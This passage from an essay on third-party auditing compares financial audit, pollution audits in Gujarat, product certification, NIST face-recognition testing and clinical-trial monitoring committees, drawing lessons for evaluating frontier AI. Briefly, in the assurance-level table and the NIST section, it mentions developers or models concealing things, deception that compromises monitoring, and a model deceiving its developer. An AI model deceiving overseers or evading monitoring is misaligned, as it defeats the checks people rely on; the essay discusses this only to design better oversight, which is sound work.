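In late 2026 the PCAOB still had its legal powers but was weaker than two years earlier. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. According to Kramer's post, the SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to shed staff. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that the board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025 and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. The board has since proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate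 their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. But it is still pursuing enforcement. In November, Prickett's *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (2026) reported that it had set up five specialist units.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Enron's collapse can't show how Andersen would have behaved if someone other than Enron had chosen and paid it, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested something close to that. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to file a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the state regulator, which gives the verdict and decides on penalties.

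The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. After Enron, three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to require rotation, without success. But plants hired the auditors themselves and paid them about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably never took all the readings.

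Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for the kind of audit they studied, and randomly assigned 233 to the new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 carried on as before. For plants in the new system:

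- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

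Near the end of the study, the researchers re-checked a sample of plants in the old system without warning the auditors. They found that the old system's reports were largely fictional. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

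The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants in the new system than at the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution accounted for most of this difference, and air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increased the average difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement. Those plants risked the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities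 in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Control over who chose, paid and checked the auditors was enough to eliminate most of the false findings, and some plants then cleaned up, even though the limits, the penalties and who imposed them had not changed. This is strong evidence that a process steward can do a great deal of good without giving a verdict. But it depended on a decision-holder willing to act on the findings. Plants that expected mild penalties barely responded.

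The experiment can't show which part of the package reduced false reports, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. Reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, re-checks give weak incentives if a reputation for leniency still wins an auditor its next client. An AI evaluator that adopts only central funding therefore can't expect an 80% fall in false reports.

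The researchers also didn't compare auditors who gave verdicts with auditors who didn't, so we can't tell from the results whether withholding a verdict makes a report more honest. They had an advantage that AI evaluators often lack, because two teams can measure the same chimney ten days apart and compare the numbers. AI evaluators can repeat one another's tests of a model, but they can't take a second measurement of the chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe.

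### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed an audit system for frontier AI that borrows heavily from finance. Its main new element is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusion. The level is separate from how safe the developer is, since an auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are poor.

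| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor could still miss | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
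| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. An AAL-3 auditor may look at any system or decision it chooses. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections and checks for tampering with the chips. Brundage and colleagues think countries might need this level to verify an agreement between the US and China. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

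METR's employee-like access at Anthropic goes well beyond what AAL-1 requires. But AAL-3 also calls for several accredited auditors and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports, and no such body exists for AI yet.

The scale partly addresses the expectation gap, because an AAL-1 label means that the auditor could not rule out deception, but it helps only readers who know this. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which the auditor is right about the system it examined but the reader applies the conclusion to the whole company. For example, a developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use a more dangerous model internally.

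To keep auditors honest, the proposal includes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and have the power to withdraw their accreditation, and a government would give final approval to its standards. It might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the nonprofit institute he co-founded will probably do some of this work itself, though only through "soft pressure", and that its main aim is not to be an auditor.

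The PCAOB's recent history shows how much such a body depends on the government above it. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove the body's board members, so that no single government could take it over. They leave open who should pay the auditors, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on replacing payment by the audited company. The options include insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. The Gujarat results support the urgency, but not any particular option.

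### Whether an auditor can give an opinion without accepted criteria

The proposal has no equivalent of the accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is both generally accepted and detailed enough. Under international standards, auditors in other fields must not take on an assurance job unless suitable criteria exist. The criteria must, among other things, be neutral and reasonably complete.

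A developer's own safety policy can fill part of the gap. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised and followed its release procedure, and give a real opinion on that. The weakness is that the developer wrote the policy, whereas financial accounts are audited against rules the company didn't write. A developer can make its policy easier to comply with by keeping it vague.

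The auditor could instead judge the risk directly. In one of the paper's sample conclusions, the auditor agrees with the company "that the risk posed by their models is currently low". Such a conclusion may be valuable, but it is closer to METR's expert judgment of Anthropic than to an audit opinion. Two auditors could both do their work properly and still disagree about whether a risk is "low", with no rule to settle the matter as there is for a company's revenue. AI auditors also lack an agreed measure of materiality, so they can't say how large a change to a model should cancel an earlier conclusion.

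Supporters of AI auditing can reply that financial audit began this way too. Accountants in the US signed opinions for decades before the profession set up a body in the 1930s to settle accounting rules, and scandals helped shape the rules on how to audit. In 1938 investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Its auditors had not checked the stock in the warehouses or written to customers to confirm their debts, because the profession did not require either. Both soon became standard practice. AI auditors may also need to start work before anyone can write good criteria. But the McKesson mistake cost investors money, and a comparable mistake about a dangerous model could be much harder to recover from. This is one reason some researchers want to settle how to gather evidence before asking anyone to certify it.

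Until better criteria exist, auditors could confine their opinions to claims they can check, such as whether the released model is the one the developer tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already allow. AI auditors could also issue a disclaimer, as financial auditors do, formally stating that they could not get enough evidence to support or reject the developer's risk report. This would require no agreement on how much risk is acceptable, and the public would learn that the developer's assurance had no outside support.

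## How standards bodies, laboratories and certifiers split the work

AI auditors have no accepted criteria to judge against, unlike the people who assess helmets, kettles and lifts. Separate organisations write the criteria for those products, test against them and certify the products that pass. This system is known as conformity assessment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish rules for each kind of organisation involved, except the regulators and buyers who decide what a certificate is worth.

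### A bicycle helmet from committee to shop

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU’s New Approach*, describe how the EU has divided the work of setting product requirements since the 1980s. Legislators write the essential requirements for a product, such as a bicycle helmet, and private standards bodies work out the technical details in "harmonised" standards. If a product meets one of these standards, the law presumes that it meets the legal requirements too. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but most use the standard.

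A committee of experts wrote the European helmet standard, EN 1078. Testers put the helmet on a dummy head and drop it about 1.5 metres onto a flat anvil. The head must not decelerate at more than 250 g, or 250 times the acceleration due to gravity. The US standard uses a 2-metre drop and a limit of 300 g. Both standards balance protection against cost, weight and comfort, so the committees had largely settled how much risk was acceptable before any laboratory received a helmet.

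The laboratory works to ISO/IEC 17025, which requires sound methods, calibrated equipment and an estimate of the uncertainty in each measurement. Suppose it measures 245 g, give or take 8 g. The reading is under the European limit, but there is about an 11% chance that the true value is over it. The laboratory could pass the helmet anyway, or it could pass only helmets that measure 242 g or less. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that reports a pass or a fail must document the rule it used and take into account the risk of a wrong pass or a wrong fail. If the helmet standard contains no such rule, the laboratory agrees one with its customer, usually the manufacturer. The two then settle by contract Rudner's problem of how sure to be before accepting a result. AI evaluators could do the same for scores close to a threshold.

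A certifier then reviews the results and the design and decides whether the helmet conforms. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard certifiers follow, the people within the organisation who evaluated a product can't make the final decision. The EU calls certifiers approved by a member state "notified bodies". With the certificate, the company can put the CE mark on its helmets and sell them across the EU for up to five years. The certifier doesn't have to check the helmets the company later produces.

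An accreditor checks the laboratory and the certifier under a third rulebook, ISO/IEC 17011. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent. Each EU country has a single national accreditor. An accreditor's assessors watch staff carry out tests, read their files and compare their results with those of other laboratories. They can suspend a laboratory's accreditation, but they never decide whether a helmet meets the standard.

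Regulators and buyers decide how much to rely on the certificate. National authorities can buy helmets in shops, test them again and order a recall if they fail. A bicycle hire company might want more than the certificate, because the impact tests in EN 1078 have long covered only straight impacts. Angled falls also twist the head, which can injure the brain. Researchers at Virginia Tech test helmets in angled impacts and publish star ratings, which help buyers choose between certified helmets.

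This division lets each body specialise, and the next body may catch its mistakes. But each also relies on work it hasn't seen. The laboratory, certifier and accreditor can all do their jobs properly while the company sells helmets with cheaper foam than the helmet they examined had.

### Face recognition tests without a pass mark

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, has tested face recognition software for more than two decades without certifying any of it. Its programme is probably the clearest example of a process steward.

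NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes how the agency tested software that developers, mostly companies, submitted in November 2018. They sent compiled programs, all built to the same NIST interface, that NIST could run without learning how they worked. NIST ran them on frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam photos and "wild" images from uncontrolled settings, and published the error rates next to the developers' names. NIST says the databases for its 2018 tests held more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. It does not give developers the test images, so they can't train their software on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

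Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, for example, reported that Iris ID's software ranked 112th in 2026 among more than 350 programs at deciding whether two border photographs show the same person. NIST set each program to wrongly match one in a million pairs of different people. At that setting, Iris ID's program failed to match 1.08% of pairs showing the same person.

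At an airport gate with 10,000 honest travellers a day, that error rate would send about 108 of them to an officer. This might be acceptable at an airport with spare officers but not at an unstaffed door. The operator could loosen the setting to turn away fewer honest travellers, but that would let in more impostors. NIST doesn't say which error is worse or how many errors are too many.

Vendors are less reticent and use NIST's results to promote their software. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) presented its results as proof that it leads the field. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) lists first place in every mugshot search, including one through a gallery of 12 million people. ROC (2025) called its own program the leading American-made solution for border checks and large investigative searches. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics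 show major gains in NIST FRTE* covered the rise of Entrust's program from 289th to 178th in one category. NIST publishes so many categories that most vendors can find one to advertise. The claims may all be accurate, but a buyer can't tell from them whether the software is good enough for its purpose.

In 2019 NIST reported that many facial recognition programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, while some of the most accurate showed little difference. Campaigners used the first finding to argue for bans, and an industry association used the second to argue against them. US Customs and Border Protection, which used software from the Japanese company NEC at airports, told Congress in 2020 that NIST's results supported its choice, but NIST had not tested the system as installed, with the agency's cameras and settings.

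In 2022 Virginia's legislature set a pass mark for face recognition programs, which NIST does not do. Police there may use one only if it has scored at least 98% true positives on a relevant NIST dataset and performs similarly across demographic groups. The law sets no limit on false positives, even though a program can raise its true positives by accepting weaker matches. The legislature had the authority to decide how much error to tolerate, but it chose a poor measure. A process steward could help prevent this by explaining which of its numbers have to be read together, without recommending limits.

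Even a well-chosen limit would not cover what people do with a match. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a search matched a blurry still from a shop's camera to his driving licence photograph. The search software included programs from NEC and Rank One (now ROC). Both companies had submitted programs to NIST, but its tests could not show how the police would treat a weak lead.

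NIST says its public tests have helped improve the technology, which is plausible because vendors compete for places in the rankings. An AI evaluator could copy the secret test sets and the common interface, but it would find it harder to get correct answers to score against. NIST can count errors because it knows who is in each photograph, whereas nobody knows whether a model would deceive its developer in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

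### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* puts sales at nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010. Investigators dated the start of the fraud to October 2002. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, as its notified body, and TÜV's certificates allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants.

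Women who sued TÜV argued that proper checks would have exposed the fraud years earlier. The table compares the certifier's duties under the EU directive then in force with what TÜV did.

| Check | Did the certifier have to do it? | What TÜV did |
|---|---|---|
| PIP's quality system | Yes, with repeat audits | Approved it in 1997 and renewed the approval three times |
| The implant's design file | Yes | Issued certificates in 2004 and 2009 |
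| Unannounced visits | Only if evidence pointed to a problem | Made none |
| The implants themselves | Only if evidence pointed to a problem | Never inspected them |
| Purchase records | Only if evidence pointed to a problem | Audited the purchasing department but missed a glaring gap |

PIP knew when the auditors were coming. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, records that the company switched production to the approved silicone before each visit and hid all traces of the unapproved silicone. The auditors therefore saw a factory that followed its procedures.

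But PIP had left evidence in its purchase records. It deleted its purchases of industrial gel from the database but didn't invent purchases of approved gel. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. They could have noticed the gap by comparing gel purchases with implant production, or by asking the only approved supplier how much gel it had delivered.

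In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says in its defence that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that criminal courts had found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. The first part of this defence has support in EU law. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that certifiers have no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. It added that a certifier must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply, and that certifiers' work is meant to protect patients. The court left each country to decide when a certifier has to pay damages.

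National courts then had to decide whether TÜV had missed such evidence and whether patients could bring claims. The German court ruled in 2020 that German law did not rule out such claims, and sent a health insurer's case over 26 women back for a new hearing. In France, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence found TÜV responsible and admitted the claims of 13,456 women, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon du 20 janvier* (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that the court awarded each of them €3,000.

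In 2023 France's highest court upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault. It cancelled the damages because the appeal court had made TÜV pay for implants sold since April 2001, before the fraud began, and it sent that question to another court. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) cites two French rulings from 2024 that held the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have exposed the defect.

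The French courts faulted TÜV for ignoring a warning in records it had already examined, which is a narrower failing than being deceived. A similar principle would make sense for embedded AI evaluators. If an evaluator comes across a large undisclosed training run, it shouldn't be able to excuse its silence on the grounds that its contract covered only cyberattack tests.

The case also shows that a verdict may rest on little evidence. Surgeons and patients could easily take the CE mark as a judgment of the implant itself, but the certifier had only examined documents and inspected the factory on announced visits. Reporting the findings without a verdict would not have helped, because findings from announced visits would have been just as misleading. The patients needed a body with a duty to check the implants themselves.

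The EU replaced the directive in 2017 with a regulation that requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, including tests on a sample of devices. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) reports that the European Commission wants to limit unannounced audits to cases where there is a specific reason for one. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, argues that this would concentrate skilled auditors on checks that catch real risks. TÜV-Verband, the certifiers' association, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that it would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association's members are paid to do audits, so it too has an interest in the outcome.

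The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026, and the TÜV-Verband again objected that there would be fewer independent checks. The manufacturers are right that routine visits take up the time of scarce auditors. But the proposed rule resembles the one the EU's court found in the old directive, and it works only if somebody notices a reason to visit. The auditors at PIP missed a good reason that existed by November 2004.

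### What an AI management certificate covers

AI companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, published in December 2023. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. A certifier checks whether it does these things. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate.

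The standard sets no minimum score or maximum level of danger for a model. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for accepting risks. It could therefore follow every procedure, conclude that a dangerous model was acceptable, release it and keep its certificate. The certificate corresponds to TÜV's approval of PIP's quality system, but involves no equivalent of TÜV's examination of the design file.

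A certificate has some value because it shows that an outsider has confirmed that somebody is responsible for each risk and that the company keeps records, which later investigators may need. But people may read too much into it, as they do with a clean audit opinion.

### The European standards for the AI Act

The EU is trying to build a fuller version of the chain for AI. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are turning these requirements into harmonised standards, drafted by their joint AI committee, JTC 21. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call such standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act.

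The committee that writes the standards also influences whether an outsider gives a verdict at all. For most high-risk uses, the Act lets developers assess their own compliance. Developers of systems that identify people by their faces or other biometrics generally need a notified body, but can avoid one by following harmonised standards in full.

The standards are behind schedule. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures that October, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the first of them, EN 18286, as adopted on 12 July 2026 and in force from 14 October. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a company manages its work, but it does so against the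 requirements of a law.

Companies that follow a published standard are presumed to comply with the Act only once the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews each finished standard against the Act and cites it if satisfied. This gives a public authority a check on the private committee, although refusing a standard would delay a programme that is already behind schedule.

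None of this will soon produce a pass mark for frontier models. The requested standards are for high-risk systems, while developers of general-purpose models have a separate Code of Practice. Scientists also don't yet know how to make the measurements that a committee would need to standardise.

### Who sits on the standards committees

Although standards bodies present their work as the consensus of everyone with an interest in it, they don't pay most of their experts, so the committees fill up with people whose employers can spare them for years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. A later complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the mix of experts on the committee and the transparency rules that apply to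 CEN and CENELEC.

These figures don't prove that the standards are lax. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, and a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. Companies also disagree with one another, since a maker of safe but expensive products gains from a strict limit. National standards bodies, not individual companies, cast the formal votes.

But companies can shape a standard without outvoting anyone. Consensus in these committees requires that no important interest keeps up its opposition, so a determined company can delay a numerical limit until the others settle for a requirement to "assess and document" the risk. Competing AI companies would all find that requirement easier to meet. The 2025 fast track may have strengthened the best-resourced members, because CEN and CENELEC drew the small drafting group from experts who were already active. According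 to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus.

Courts have opened the process a little. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen trace a series of rulings that gradually subjected private standard-setting to principles of EU law. In March 2024 the EU's top court went further and ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, which the standards bodies normally sell. Outsiders who can read the finished text can criticise a limit, though by then the committee has chosen it.

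A laboratory may have no stake in whether a product passes, but that doesn't make the limit it applies neutral. If AI developers write most of a standard, an independent evaluator that tests their models against it applies their view of acceptable risk. NIST avoids this by publishing error rates without setting a limit. An evaluator that uses someone else's limit could at least name who set it and report how far the result was above or below it, so that a reader with a stricter view can reach a different conclusion.

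## Clinical trial monitoring committees

NIST publishes error rates and leaves the judgment to others. The committees that monitor drug trials, by contrast, see the most sensitive data while a trial is running and often tell the company only whether the trial should continue.

Three bodies share the work in a clinical trial. The sponsor, usually a drug company, designs, pays for and runs the trial. In a blinded trial, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor's staff don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. A data monitoring committee, made up of a few outside experts, sees unblinded results comparing the two groups and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The regulator, which in the US is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), later decides whether the company may sell the drug.

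A monitoring committee has to look at a trial's results early because the drug may be killing people. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that calmed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Two of them, encainide and flecainide, calmed the heartbeat, but 63 of the patients who took them died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. A doctor who lost one of these patients would have blamed the heart disease, but the committee could compare the groups. The investigators stopped that part of the trial in 1989.

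Someone other than the people running a trial should review its interim results, because doctors who learn that one treatment is slightly ahead may stop enrolling patients or treat them differently. It was once common for the people running trials to see these results. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results before the trial ended. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for when to do so.

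### How a committee works

The US FDA's guidance on these committees dates from 2006. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is a draft replacement. It was still not final in July 2026, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026), a blog post by Advarra, a company that supports such committees. The FDA's list of guidance issued from January to 20 October 2026 doesn't include a final version.

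The international guideline on running trials, E6(R3), comes from ICH, a council of regulators and drug industry associations. It took effect in the EU in July 2025 (EMA, *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*), and FDA (2025) issued it as final US guidance that September.

Most trials aren't required to have a monitoring committee. US regulations require one only for emergency research that may enroll patients without their consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one when patients are at risk of death or serious illness. ICH leaves the choice to the sponsor, but expects committees to have relevant expertise and written procedures, manage conflicts of interest, and document their decisions.

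The written procedures, called a charter, list the questions the committee will address, the recommendations it may make, the data it will see, the schedule, and who may attend which meetings. The FDA wants every member to agree to the charter before anyone analyses interim data, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Otherwise people could write the rules to suit results they had already seen. For the same reason, members who have seen unblinded results should not redesign the trial.

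A committee typically has three to nine members, mostly doctors, with at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist. The sponsor normally appoints and pays them. Apart from that fee, they should have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors and no other role in the trial. The FDA also says that people with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. But it warns that defining independence too strictly would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, nearly all of whom have worked with somebody in the field. AI evaluators also recruit from a small pool of experts.

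The sponsor chooses the committee that monitors its trial, which is the same weakness that Duflo and colleagues exposed in Gujarat. The danger is probably smaller here because committee members usually have main jobs elsewhere and can afford to lose the fee.

An independent statistician, who has no vote and no say in how the trial is run, prepares the unblinded figures for the monitoring committee. A separate adjudication committee decides whether each reported event really was, for example, a heart attack, without knowing which treatment the patient received. The monitoring committee should not do this itself because it knows how the treatment groups are faring. The pathologists who read the dioxin slides could not be blinded in this way because liver damage revealed which slides came from the higher doses.

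A meeting often begins with an open session in which the sponsor can discuss recruitment, dropouts and data quality. The sponsor then leaves, and the members and the independent statistician compare the groups in a closed session. The committee's report can usually be as short as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." The committee may instead recommend a lower dose, a warning to patients, a pause in enrolment or an end to the trial. The FDA advises committees that recommend a change to give the sponsor only the data it needs to make a decision, so that the trial can remain blinded if it continues.

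The sponsor makes the final decision. Sponsors almost always accept the committee's recommendation, according to *Interim Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington. They have good reason to, since the FDA asks to be told of every recommendation that concerns the product's safety, and a sponsor that rejected one would later have to ask the same agency to approve its drug.

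### Five looks at the same trial

A committee that looks at the data often will eventually see an apparent harm or benefit, even if the drug does nothing. Statisticians measure the difference between the groups with a z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The usual 5% test counts a difference as significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when the treatments are equally good.

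Suppose the committee applies that test five times, after each fifth of the data comes in, and stops at the first significant result. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and with ten looks it rises to 19%. Five independent tests would give a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, but the actual figure is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients. Pocock remarked that unadjusted testing gave an unscrupulous investigator "ample scope" to demonstrate an advance in cancer treatment.

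The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. Pocock's method uses the same stricter limit every time, a z of 2.41 for five looks. This makes it harder to get a positive result at the end, and the University of Washington notes that Pocock recommends against it. A more popular method, named after Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, makes the early limits very strict and relaxes them as data accumulate. With five equal looks, the limit at look *i* is 2.04 × √(5/*i*).

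| Look | Share of the data | z needed to stop | Equivalent two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

These limits bring the overall chance of a false positive back to 5%. They only slightly increase the number of patients needed, because the final limit is close to the ordinary 1.96. The increase is less than 3%, according to a course exercise from the University of Athens.

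In a hypothetical trial that will enrol 1,000 patients in each group, there are 400 in each at the second look, and 80 have died on placebo and 54 on the drug. The z-score is about 2.5, which would be significant if this were the only analysis. But it is well below the 3.23 needed to stop at this look, so the committee would normally let the trial continue. If the drug's early lead was luck, the final count might be 200 deaths on placebo and 185 on the drug, a z-score of only 0.85.

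### Why the boundaries are guides

Now suppose the 80 deaths were on the drug and the 54 on placebo. The z-score is the same size, but the committee might well recommend stopping. The FDA says it is usually right to demand less proof to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. The trial's statisticians can write a lower limit for harm into the plan, but somebody has to decide how much lower, which is the value judgment Rudner described.

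A boundary also covers only one measure, while patients care about several. Pocock thought nobody could expect doctors to accept a significance test as the sole criterion for stopping, and that they would also consider side effects, earlier experience and other trials. When a drug crosses the boundary for benefit, the FDA wants the committee and sponsor to ask whether they have enough data on safety, important subgroups and how long the benefit lasts. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, uses the term "stopping guidelines". Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reported that FDA guidance similarly lets committee recommendations depart from the planned algorithm in trials that adjust their design as data come in.

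In the Women's Health Initiative, a US trial of hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women, the monitoring committee had investigators tell participants in 2000 and again in 2001 that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots had increased. The trial continued because the overall balance of benefit and harm was still unclear. In May 2002, the breast cancer results crossed their stopping boundary and an index combining several diseases also indicated net harm, so the committee recommended stopping the trial.

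Committees are free to depart from a boundary. If a committee continues a trial after a drug crosses the boundary for benefit, it doesn't raise the chance of a false positive, although patients on placebo may lose out. But if it stops early and declares success without reaching the boundary, it gives up the guarantee that this chance is at most 5%. The boundaries are therefore most useful for keeping committees from declaring success too soon.

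Stopping for futility, when success looks unlikely, has the opposite danger. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after an interim analysis predicted failure. When the company analysed more data later that year, only one of the two trials looked positive. Experts argued for years about what the results meant, partly because the trials had ended early.

### The dispute over AstraZeneca's 79%

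Monitoring committees normally work in private, but in March 2021 one clashed publicly with a sponsor. On 22 March, AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III Trial Met Primary Efficacy Endpoint in Preventing COVID-19* announced that the company's vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic Covid-19. The figure came from a planned interim analysis of 141 cases among 32,449 participants.

That night the committee told the company and US officials that it was concerned about the announcement. Early on Tuesday the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the government institute that had set up the committee, made the objection public. Its statement, reproduced in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*, said the company might have used outdated information that gave "an incomplete view of the efficacy data". ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges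 New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) describes a letter in which the committee put the efficacy at 69% to 74% and accused the company of deliberately misleading the public.

AstraZeneca replied that it had reported a pre-specified analysis with a cut-off of 17 February, and promised newer figures. On Thursday AstraZeneca (2021) reported 76% efficacy in the main analysis, based on 190 cases, and called this consistent with the earlier number.

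The published figures allow a rough estimate of the vaccine's efficacy in the later period. Two people received the vaccine for each one who received a placebo. An efficacy of 79% with 141 cases therefore implies about 42 cases in the vaccine group and 99 in the placebo group, while 76% with 190 cases implies about 62 and 128. The 49 added cases therefore include about 20 in the vaccine group and 29 in the placebo group, which corresponds to an efficacy of about 66%. With so few cases, the true figure for that period could have been between about 40% and 80%.

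So the committee was right that newer data made the vaccine look less effective, but chance could explain the drop. *US phase 3 results enable FDA review of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine*, published by the British HIV charity i-Base, called the committee's intervention unhelpful and criticised it for undermining confidence in a vaccine when the committee's own estimate was so far out. The full results, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that September, undercut that criticism. They put efficacy at 74% based on 203 cases, at the top of the committee's range.

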